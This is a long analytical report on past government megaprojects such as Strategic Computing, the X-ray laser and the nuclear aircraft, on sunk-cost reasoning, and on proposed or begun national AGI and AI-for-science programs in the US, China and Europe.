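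Roland and Shiman titled part of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". To be ready for each public test, the contractor had to settle on software early and favor methods that worked on the test road, which left little time to try new ideas from universities. DARPA also paid for a research vehicle with fewer public deadlines at Carnegie Mellon University. That work lasted longer, and in 1995 one of the university's later vehicles steered itself most of the way across the United States.

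Another group looked for a generic expert system, a single reasoning package that DARPA hoped would work with rules about driving, flying or naval warfare. Ordinary expert systems took years to build because collecting the specialists' rules was slow. DARPA gave contracts to two California companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. Both produced software, but neither product became the common core of the military applications. A program can diagnose a fault by working through a chain of if-then rules, but planning a route requires reasoning about space and time. Rule-based programs also lacked the common sense to handle situations their rules didn't cover.

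The parts of the pyramid failed to join partly because they all started at once. The vehicle's builders needed computers in 1984, so they bought commercial ones instead of waiting for DARPA's new machines. When the parallel computers arrived, they had little software, and most AI researchers were used to other equipment. Cooper and Kahn left in 1985, as did Lynn Conway, the engineer who had organized the program. Roland and Shiman's book lists seven DARPA directors between 1983 and 1993, one of them acting.

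Better management might have joined the program's parts, but it probably would not have produced machine intelligence. The planners thought vision would need at least 10 billion instructions a second, hundreds of times more than the fastest conventional computers of 1983 could execute. The program had largely solved this hardware problem by the early 1990s, when the largest parallel computers reached roughly that speed, but the science of vision was still missing. Reliable computer vision came about twenty years later, from neural networks trained on huge collections of images.

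Nobody formally canceled Strategic Computing. DARPA gradually moved what remained into a government-wide program for high-performance computing, so the agency never had to report whether it had met the original goal. Even the program's veterans disagreed about what that goal had been.

### The X-ray laser

In the dispute over the X-ray laser, scientists used a real result to support untested claims. The laser was a proposed SDI weapon, powered by a nuclear explosion, that would fire beams of X-rays in the instant before the blast destroyed it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested the idea underground.

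GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reported that even the critics named in the press accepted that the device had produced laser light, but they disputed how much. The intense pulse affected the measuring equipment, which made the power readings inaccurate. Livermore presented its results to SDI officials in June 1985 and had to correct them at another briefing in July.

By then the claims had gone much further. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) traces them to December 1983, when the physicist Edward Teller wrote to the president's science adviser, George Keyworth. Teller said that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who managed Livermore's nuclear design work, drafted a correction that changed the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel,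 preferred that Woodruff not send the correction, and Woodruff did not send it.

The auditors found that Livermore's scientists had not agreed on a number, such as 80%, for how closely a result had to match a prediction to count as quantitative agreement. Woodruff himself told Keyworth in January that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement". The argument could not be settled from the data because nobody had defined the terms before the test.

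In December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, a senior arms control official, about a much more powerful version. He said one laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. No one had done a nuclear test of this version. Woodruff drafted another letter, in which he called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely". He estimated that even the original design would need about $150 million a year for several years to become bright enough, and billions more to become a weapon. Batzel again preferred that he not send it, partly because it discussed budgets. Woodruff explained his doubts to Nitze in person but left him nothing in writing.

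In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed the CIA director, using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. Woodruff told the auditors that he could not get a meeting with the director to give his own view.

GAO's 1988 audit compared what Teller and Wood had said with the laboratory's official statements and found that most were similar. The auditors did not check whether either side was correct, so this finding does not show that Teller was right. The Livermore scientists they interviewed disagreed with one another. Batzel had told Congress in 1986 that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized laser, though he told the auditors that none refuted it either. According to The Scientist, a congressman demanded in 1989 that GAO retract the audit, and GAO refused.

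The United States never built the weapon, but some of the officials who received these claims told an Energy Department investigator that they had not felt misled, since they were used to optimistic advocates. That may be true of Keyworth, who was a physicist. A sponsor without that training would have benefited more from a rule requiring the program's manager to attach a written assessment to any scientist's claim about a test.

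### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The Army's Homing Overlay Experiment tested whether an interceptor could find a missile warhead by its heat and destroy it by colliding with it. The first three attempts, in 1983, missed, but the fourth, in June 1984, hit.

Nine years later the New York Times quoted former Reagan administration officials as saying that the Pentagon had rigged the test to mislead the Soviet Union and had also misled Congress. The Los Angeles Times repeated the accusation in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, and Congress asked for an audit.

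GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that there had been a plan to make near misses look like hits. The plan covered the first two tests but did not affect their outcomes, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. The hit in the fourth test was genuine. The interceptor was guided by its own sensor and destroyed the target by collision alone, without an explosive charge. But the Army had made the target easier for the sensor to detect in infrared light. The auditors thought this reasonable, because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. The Pentagon had not told Congress about the deception plan or the brighter target.

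The test was good evidence that one object can hit another at such speeds, which many people had doubted, but weak evidence about reliability. Even if all four attempts had been identical, one hit in four would be consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 1% to 80%. The experiment also didn't address the harder problem of finding real warheads among decoys in a large attack. The deception plan did lasting damage too, by giving Congress a reason to doubt a real result.

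### The nuclear aircraft

The nuclear aircraft program had several successes on the ground, but it never came close to producing a useful airplane. It began in May 1946, when bombers could not reach distant targets and return without refueling. A reactor could in principle keep a jet engine running for days. In 1948, a review group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that some form of nuclear flight was probably achievable. It expected the work to take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion, according to *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology on a private website.

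The main difficulty was weight. A reactor gives off radiation that would kill the crew without heavy shielding. The shield has to surround the reactor, so a larger reactor needs a much heavier shield. A lead shell 10 centimeters thick weighs about 4 tons around a reactor one meter across and about 16 tons around one two meters across. Real shields also needed other materials to stop neutrons.

Designers saved weight by putting part of the shield around the reactor and the rest around the crew. This left everything else on the airplane exposed, so the program had to study how radiation affected tires, oil, insulation and electronics.

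Two companies worked on different engines. In General Electric's direct cycle, air heated up as it passed through the reactor, then left through the back of the engine. This was simple, but air carries heat poorly, so the reactor had to be large and its shield heavy. In Pratt & Whitney's indirect cycle, liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to radiators in the engine. The reactor could be smaller, but as late as 1959 nobody had used the planned coolant in a reactor, and Pratt & Whitney had never built a reactor.

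GAO's 1963 audit describes the tests in detail. In November 1954 a small experimental reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reached the temperatures a jet engine needs. In January 1956 a jet engine on the ground in Idaho ran entirely on heat from a reactor. By January 1961 General Electric had started two engines on nuclear power alone. The Air Force made 47 flights with a reactor aboard a conventional bomber to test shielding. None of these tests showed that a reactor and shield light enough to fly could power an aircraft that outperformed an ordinary bomber.

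Meanwhile the goal kept changing.

| From | Goal | Why it changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 | Fly a nuclear-powered test plane by 1956–57 | The National Security Council judged the program unnecessary |
| May 1953 | Research on reactors and components | The Air Force declared an urgent need for a nuclear bomber |
| November 1954 | A bomber capable of supersonic flight, in service from 1963 | The design became too heavy and its supersonic range too short |
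| January 1957 | Develop engines, with no plan to fly | Members of Congress asked for a definite goal |
| April 1957 | A first flight in 1963 or 1964 | President Eisenhower rejected plans for an early flight of little military use |
| March 1958 | A slower but useful military plane | The Air Force wanted a plane that could stay aloft with missiles |
| October 1958 | The missile-carrying plane | The Pentagon's research director opposed a flight program |
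| July 1959 | Better reactors, with a choice of engine around 1962 | President Kennedy canceled the program |

Herbert York, the research director, wrote in July 1959 that only a very small part of the roughly $900 million spent so far had gone into reactors with potentially high performance. Most had gone into materials that could "fly soonest", engine machinery, and buildings that only a flight program would need. After 13 years the program was still at least four years from flying a plane that could "just barely fly". An Air Force advisory panel had similarly warned in October 1956 that the push for an early aircraft was crowding out research.

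The government was also slow to make and communicate decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission asked the Pentagon in December 1948 whether a nuclear airplane had military value, and got an answer in March 1951. In December 1958 the commission decided not to allow test flights from its Idaho site, but it did not tell the Pentagon until September 1959. Designs for a flight base there had already cost $780,000.

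Aviation Week (1963) took GAO's audit to mean that constant reviews and changes of direction had doomed the program. GAO said only that such a complex program needed fairly stable objectives to reach its goal efficiently, and it did not judge whether each change was justified. The Air Force replied that the goals had changed because officials were weighing new technical estimates against military needs.

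The Air Force had a point. The supersonic bomber had two years of fairly steady support and failed because available materials could not meet its requirements. Ballistic missiles were also taking over much of the bomber's job. With a stable goal, the program might still have failed, only at lower cost. The auditors identified $17.1 million of facilities that the program had barely or never used, less than 2% of its total cost of $1.04 billion. These included an $8.1 million test building in Idaho. To judge whether the rest was well spent, the auditors would have had to decide whether the airplane was worth pursuing at all.

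Congress's atomic energy committee was the program's strongest supporter, and the false report of a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber helped delay its cancellation. In his last budget, in January 1961, Eisenhower cut the program in half by keeping only one engine, without saying which. Kennedy canceled the program on March 28. He told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote possibility and that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. More than 7,000 contractor employees were then working on the program.

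### Why failing programs survive

The nuclear aircraft had contractors in Ohio, Connecticut, Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, and a test station in Idaho. Economists have studied how this kind of regional support keeps weak programs alive. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by Cohen, Noll and Banks, examined six American programs: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. Cohen told Michaud that only the satellites had been worth their cost, though she also considered the solar program a success in some respects (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*).

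Their explanation is largely political. Early research is cheap and employs few people, so few politicians care about it. Building a large plant brings contracts and jobs to many districts, which gives legislators a reason to defend the project even if it is unlikely to succeed. Elections also reward visible results within a few years, which encourages managers to build before the research is finished. By the time the evidence suggests the program will fail, it has more defenders than when it looked promising.

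A successful program can lack political support for the same reason. NASA gave up much of its research on communications satellites in the early 1970s, partly because private companies objected to a government competitor. Contractors on a failing project depend on it, but companies that benefit from a successful technology may no longer need the program that developed it.

Cohen and Noll were especially harsh about the synthetic fuels program, writing that it had "a quality of madness to it". The Cato Institute, which quotes the passage, opposes most programs of this kind and had a motive to choose that line. Hart (2017), in *Across the "Second Valley of Death"*, draws a different conclusion from government energy projects, arguing that the United States needs more demonstration projects, in a varied portfolio, because new energy technologies cannot otherwise reach the market. These views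 are compatible if the government funds several projects and is willing to close some of them.

Six programs are too few to establish how often politics keeps failing programs going, and most of the six were meant to produce commercial technologies. A military program has a single customer that can lose interest, as the Air Force's civilian superiors eventually did. Political support can also disappear for reasons unrelated to a project's merits. Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993 after spending $1.7 billion. Stever, who had helped oversee it, thought the resignation of House Speaker Jim Wright, a powerful Texan, was decisive.

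Some programs do stop for technical reasons. The Energy Department ended Antares, a fusion laser at Los Alamos, in 1985. Its long-wavelength light heated the fuel too early, as Shiva's had at Livermore. GAO's *Nuclear Science* (1990) reports that fixing this looked impractical and expensive. The decision was probably easier because work toward the same goal continued on shorter-wavelength lasers elsewhere.

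### Counting only future costs

A sponsor deciding whether to continue a program should compare only future costs with future benefits, because the money already spent is gone either way.

Suppose a program has spent $1 billion and needs another $1 billion to finish. It has a 30% chance of success, and success would be worth $1.5 billion. Continuing would lose $550 million on average (0.3 × $1.5 billion − $1 billion), so the sponsor should stop. The same calculation supports continuing a program that has wasted $3 billion but needs only $200 million more for the same chance at the same payoff, because continuing would gain $250 million on average.

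Kennedy's argument followed this rule. He mentioned the money already spent, but his case for cancellation rested on the additional $1 billion and the poor prospects.

The sponsor should also check whether it can buy a smaller piece of the program. In the first example, suppose the next $100 million pays for a test that conclusively shows whether the technology works, and finishing it would then cost $900 million. If the sponsor runs the test and continues only after a pass, the expected value is 0.3 × (1.5 − 0.9) − 0.1 = $0.08 billion, or $80 million. The test is therefore worth funding, even though committing to the whole program now is not.

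This was the best argument for keeping the nuclear aircraft alive a little longer. An advisory group had recommended continuing with both engines until critical tests around 1962, then choosing one. That was a sensible stage gate, but it came about twelve years late. A test is also worth paying for only if success would be valuable enough. If the prize in the example falls from $1.5 billion to $1 billion, the test loses $70 million on average. By 1961 missiles had greatly reduced the value of a nuclear bomber, so Kennedy could reasonably cancel the program without waiting for the results.

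Programs can abuse the rule by always claiming to be nearly finished. Suppose managers promise every year that $200 million more will certainly produce something worth $300 million. Continuing looks right each year, and after five years the sponsor has spent $1 billion. The sponsor should still not count past spending as a cost, but should judge the current forecast by how accurate the earlier ones were. If the last three estimates of the remaining cost were each half the true figure, the sponsor should double the next one.

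The nuclear aircraft's forecasts, taken from GAO's history, should have been a warning.

| Date of forecast | Expected first flight | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 | 1956–57 | About 5 |
| September 1955 | Second half of 1960 | About 5 |
| April 1957 | Late 1963 or 1964 | About 7 |
| July 1960 | Mid-1965 | 5 |

After eight years of work, the first flight was as far away as when the forecasts began. Budget cuts and changes of goal caused some of the delay, so the engineers were not entirely to blame. But a sponsor had no reason to expect the cuts and changes to end.

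A sponsor deciding whether to stop should count the losses that stopping would cause, such as contract penalties and the breakup of an experienced team, because they are still to come. It should also count the value of anything it can sell or reuse.

### What by-products are worth

Defenders of a failed program usually point to what else it produced. Defenders of Strategic Computing have a good case, because the program supported a chip-fabrication service called MOSIS and helped develop parallel computers.

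Manufacturing an experimental chip was too expensive for most university researchers. MOSIS put many researchers' designs on the same silicon wafer and divided the bill among them. If a production run costs $50,000 and carries 50 designs, each researcher pays $1,000. Students could design a chip and have a working copy within a few months.

But DARPA had started MOSIS in 1981, two years before Strategic Computing, and researchers at Berkeley were already using it for an influential new kind of processor. Strategic Computing therefore deserves credit only for expanding the service, and DARPA could have paid for that expansion without promising a driverless vehicle.

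Parallel computing is a harder case. DARPA paid for much of the early development of the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 simple processors. It also helped researchers obtain parallel machines, which gave many of them their first experience of programming one. The company that made the Connection Machine went bankrupt in 1994, and later supercomputers mostly used large numbers of ordinary microprocessors. Other companies and governments were also building parallel computers in the 1980s, so the credit is difficult to divide, as it is for the discoveries of the cancer virus program.

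One way to estimate how much credit a program deserves for a by-product is to ask how much sooner the by-product arrived because of the program. If a new tool saves researchers $50 million a year and the program made it available three years earlier, the program gets credit for $150 million, however long people use the tool.

The sponsor should then subtract what the same money would have produced elsewhere. If the tool cost $100 million, and ordinary research grants return $1.20 for each dollar, the grants would have produced $120 million of benefits. The tool's $150 million of benefits exceeds that by $30 million. But if the program spent another $900 million on a goal it never reached, grants would have produced $1.08 billion of benefits with that money. The program as a whole would have produced $1.05 billion less than the grants.

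Nobody knows the true return on research grants, so a real estimate would have a wide range. Some by-products also depend on the main goal. People working on a difficult machine run into problems that nobody would have thought to include in a grant application, and the demand for new computers gave chip designers a reason to use MOSIS. A reviewer can allow for this by asking the program's scientists which results came from trying to reach the goal and which they could have pursued separately.

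The Atomic Energy Commission made a much vaguer claim for the nuclear aircraft. It told GAO that the work on heat-resistant materials and radiation shielding was very valuable to the space program, but that nobody could calculate how much time and money it had saved. After the cancellation, the commission budgeted about $20 million for a year of research on high-temperature materials and reactors. The aircraft program had spent $150 million a year, according to Congress's atomic energy committee. The new research benefited from laboratories and experience that the old program had paid for, but the government could evidently continue much of the useful work without trying to build the airplane.

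## National AGI programs proposed or begun

Private companies are already trying to build advanced AI, so a government that wants it does not have to build it itself. Proposals for national programs therefore differ mainly in the role they give the state.

| Role of the state | Who builds the AI | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Build AGI | Companies or laboratories working for the government | The 2024 call for a new Manhattan Project |
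| Use AI for science | Companies, universities and national laboratories | The Genesis Mission |
| Own or compel developers | Companies with the state as shareholder, or under its orders | Nationalization, public stakes, the Defense Production Act |
| Supervise developers | Companies, subject to outside checks | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence |

### Proposals for the state to build AGI

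In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put an AGI program first among its 32 recommendations to Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, recommends a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

The definition that follows sets two different standards. AGI means systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but it also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched a competent professional in every field would meet the first standard and fail the second. With this wording, managers could declare success or ask for another decade of funding on the same evidence. (The web version, on the page USCC's *Recommendations*, has "usurp" instead of "surpass", presumably a slip.)

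The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders before any others. A DX rating determines who gets scarce chips first but does not increase the supply.

The recommendation has no budget, deadline, test of success or lead agency. Martina and Tong (2024) also noted in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that it lacked a specific investment strategy.

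The commission does not appear to have publicly repeated the idea in its later annual recommendations. The public text of USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes no AGI program, though one item, on technology competition with China, is classified. The list does set a goal for quantum computing, "Quantum First" by 2030, and names three fields in which quantum computers should show an advantage.

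USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the report's recommendations and mentions no AGI program. The AI proposals it describes are defensive. One would require security reviews before Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are put to sensitive uses. Another would require companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to show that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

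Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a state program in more detail five months before the commission's 2024 report. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts under government direction, perhaps as contractors, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He also argues for such a program, because he thinks it would be reckless to leave superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to a startup.

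*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, is mostly about how to protect such a program. It warns that foreign spies could steal the models and that data centers depend on Chinese parts. It also describes an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for months. It also covers the risks of losing control of the AI and giving too much power to whoever commands it. The report offers useful requirements for a program but doesn't show that the program could reach its goal.

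Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, formerly the Defense Department's chief AI officer, want a large program but reject the Manhattan Project as a model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that AGI will resemble a general-purpose technology more than a single decisive weapon, so the country that uses it most widely will gain most. They think a secret military project would lose public trust, as they believe nuclear power did because people associated it with the bomb. They also think such a project would draw the United States into a contest to build power plants and data centers, at which China excels.

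One proposal calls for a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo. It would spread AI through the economy, develop uses such as health care and personalized education, pay for technical approaches that companies neglect, and fund safety research. It would also build up national data and energy supplies and pursue diplomacy with China.

Funding neglected approaches would give some protection against lock-in. But Apollo had one easily checked goal, while this program has at least half a dozen, most of them open-ended. Managing it would be more like managing the War on Cancer, which put research, prevention and treatment under one ambitious name. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, even though it was an open civilian program, so making this program open and civilian would not necessarily reassure China.

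### How large a program could be

None of these proposals has a budget, but *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much computing a very large budget could buy. The paper, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures the size of a training run, the long calculation that produces a model, by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

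Their first method estimates computing from spending. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year, and the same share today would be about $122 billion. NASA's share at the height of Apollo was 0.8%, or $244 billion today. Berg and Ho assume that a program spends the larger amount every year for three years, with 80% going to hardware, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. Running the chips for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed would then perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

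The second method starts from the chips that American companies were likely to own anyway. Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales and got the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Pooling all of these for 100 days gives about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their main estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and 500 times the largest known when they wrote.

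The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Electricity did not look like the main obstacle, though, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027.

The estimate depends on some generous assumptions. Berg and Ho assume political support and leave out the rise in chip prices that such a large buyer would cause. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could cut off the supply just when the government most wanted the program. Engineers would also need time for intermediate experiments, because a training run hundreds of times larger than any before it is likely to fail in new ways. The estimate also covers only the amount of computing and does not show that the program would achieve AGI.

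Private spending has since made an Apollo-sized budget look less impressive. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centers. At that rate, its data center sales would be roughly $430 billion a year. If two thirds of that came from American buyers, they would be spending about $290 billion a year with one supplier, more than the $244 billion in the estimate.

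A government could therefore spend as much as it did on Apollo and still buy less computing than the private sector. To run the largest project, it would have to pool the companies' chips, and much of the estimated speedup comes from this pooling. Berg and Ho calculate that consolidation alone would give the leading project four to five times as much computing, or about one year of progress, since training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Pooling would take chips away from whatever the companies had been using them for, including serving customers and doing their own research.

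The 2027 date also depended on a program starting soon after July 2025. A program that Congress approved now could not spend three years of funding by 2027, but it could still pool chips that companies have already bought.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the largest American program that officials compare to the Manhattan Project, but its goal is to use AI for research. President Trump launched it in November 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, says it aims to double scientific productivity within a decade.

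That goal has a deadline and a numerical target, but it also needs an agreed measure of progress. AI makes it easy to double the number of scientific papers without doubling discoveries. Counting patents or the cost of an experiment would produce different results, so the department should choose a measure now.

The Genesis Mission's goals have already grown. The original order focused on speeding up AI development and building a shared computing platform for science. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, lists doubling research productivity and several quantum technology goals among the aims added during the first year. This leaves unclear whether doubling productivity was the founding purpose or a later addition, which is a good reason to keep a change log from the first day.

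The first awards are for ordinary scientific problems. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), the first year's portfolio reached 297 projects in October. Twelve of these moved to a second phase and share $159 million, about $13 million each on average. One team will simulate an experimental fusion machine so that its operators can test settings on a computer first. Another will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size. A third will design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

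The announcement says these teams will use "Super Intelligence", a term that the president told federal agencies in September 2026 to use for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. A foreign analyst who took the announcement literally, as the department's plan to build superintelligence, would badly misjudge the program.

The mission's funding is less clear. Besides the $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies, companies have promised $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models. But both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would instead allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. In late November the department was still operating at the previous year's funding levels. Darío Gil, who directs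 the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding".

This gap between promises and new appropriations has led to a disagreement over funding for other research. In his interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. An agency that makes commitments without new money usually either cuts something else or relabels work it would have funded anyway, as Soviet designers did when they listed the Mir space station as part of their answer to SDI. Congress could find out which by asking each agency what its Genesis projects were called the year before and which grants it did not renew.

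### Ownership and compulsion

A state can also try to control AI through the companies that make it. Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, argued in *Politico* in 2023 that nationalization was the only way to control AI. Most later proposals are milder. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI data centers and keep the profits. He also said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its own data centers.

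In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The purchase wasn't meant to build AGI, and the government got no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. Foreign governments have invested in AI developers through state-backed funds. Abu Dhabi's MGX owns part of OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owns part of Anthropic. Small stakes like these let the public share in the profits, but they don't let a government set a company's research goals or stop a dangerous experiment.

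The government can compel companies without owning shares in them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts for national defense, and the DX rating in the 2024 recommendation is based on the same law. The government used the act over 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Berg and Ho. President Biden invoked it in 2023 to make AI developers report their largest training runs, in an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

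In February 2026, according to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. The threat showed that officials were willing to consider compulsion over a fairly narrow disagreement about the terms on which the military could use an existing product. Nobody proposed taking over the company's research.

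Among opponents of state control, Chessen and Martell object that a secret, centralized program would put too much power in a few hands. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, saying that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. The administration's policy also leaves development to companies. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that a White House official reduced the government's AI plan to three priorities in January 2026: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology.

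### Supervising private developers

Government supervision of AI companies has advanced further than government ownership, though so far mostly by agreement. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

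The order of those dates is awkward because companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. An auditor that depends on a developer for its fee also has a reason to be lenient, like the NIF review committee that reported to the laboratory's director. The government could reduce this incentive by approving the auditors itself or requiring companies to change them every few years.

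Legislation could make such checks compulsory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, has sections on transparency for the most advanced models, independent verification, whistleblower protection, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing office for testing AI.

Supervising companies does not commit the government to an AGI deadline or a technical approach. Supervision would still be useful if the government later decided to build AGI itself, since a government program would need outside auditors at least as much as a company does.

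### What China and Europe have started

The case for an American crash program depends heavily on what China is doing. China's main published policy, the "AI Plus" plan issued by its cabinet, the State Council, in August 2025, aims to spread the use of AI. It targets more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan is closer to Chessen and Martell's program than to a Manhattan Project.

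The commission's own staff describe a similar strategy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on manufacturing. It argues that open models take less computing to deploy, so Chinese manufacturers can adopt them widely and collect industrial data that improves later systems. The paper warns that China could gain an advantage this way even if export controls kept it from training the largest models. An American race to AGI would not obviously counter that strategy.

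China's government funds its AI developers. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI industry fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that giving away open-weight models is a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, "backed by state policy and capital". The committee was arguing for restrictions on those models, so it had some reason to emphasize state direction. China's military also wants Nvidia's best chips, and export controls have held it back, according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). This is good evidence that the state is interested in AI, but it does not establish that China has a crash program for AGI.

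Some Chinese bodies name general AI as their goal. Beijing's city government published measures to promote it in 2023, although the Chinese term can also mean existing general-purpose models. The clearest case is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government support. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, has long argued that large language models are the wrong route and favors systems that learn from a simulated environment, somewhat as a child does. If he is right, an analyst who tracks only China's large data centers could miss the important work.

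The European Union is mainly paying for computers. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) aims to raise €20 billion in public and private money for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips for training large models. Five gigafactories would have about half a million chips. If each chip were equal to an H100, that would be less than 2% of the 27 million in Berg and Ho's estimate. Newer chips are several times faster, but the European total would still be much smaller.

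In November 2025, the European Commission started RAISE, an even smaller counterpart to Genesis. The pilot has €107 million to give scientists computing power, data and training in AI. Like Genesis, it is meant to help researchers use AI, and it can succeed without anyone building AGI.

### Which programs are funded to build AGI

As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to be funding a crash program to build AGI. Congress has not created the one the commission recommended in 2024. The Genesis Mission and RAISE are funded to support science, and the European gigafactories are meant to provide computing for many users. The Beijing institute comes closest, since it receives public support and says that general AI is its aim, but it is a research institute without the budget or published deadline of a crash program.

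Governments may also be funding work they have not disclosed. One of the commission's recommendations to Congress is classified. A few hundred researchers with a modest data center would be easy to conceal. A program as large as the one Berg and Ho describe would be much harder to hide, because it would need tens of millions of chips and more electricity than New York City.

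## Is the science of AGI ready for a state program?

A national AGI program would have to solve two scientific problems: how to build a system that can do nearly all intellectual work, and how to align it, which means making it reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other, so a reviewer should ask the four readiness questions about each separately.

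| Question | Building capable systems | Aligning them |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone shown the effect at small scale? | Yes in mathematics, less clearly in everyday work | Yes, for failures that a test can measure |
| Does theory predict what happens at larger scale? | It predicts one measure well, but not which abilities appear | No |
| Is there an agreed measure of success? | No, because definitions of AGI conflict | Only for particular failures |
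| Can researchers list the remaining unknowns? | Mostly | Partly, since some failures may appear only in stronger systems |

The science of building capable systems is close to ready for a large program. The science of aligning them is not.

### What AI systems can already do

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A month before the proof, OpenAI had posted solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch reported, out of about 4,000 it had tried, or roughly one in eleven.

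AI has also improved at unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle worlds whose rules the player must work out. Its designers expected AI to need many more moves than people, even when it succeeded. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed no more moves than people, on average.

The results from ordinary work are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capability. One research group is a narrow sample, but a system that matched people at nearly all intellectual work should pass such a test at almost any organization.

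One likely reason is that the models lack some basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030.

Models are also weak at choosing what to study. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely proposed the specific approaches that people went on to pursue. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models had not simply seen opportunities that people missed.

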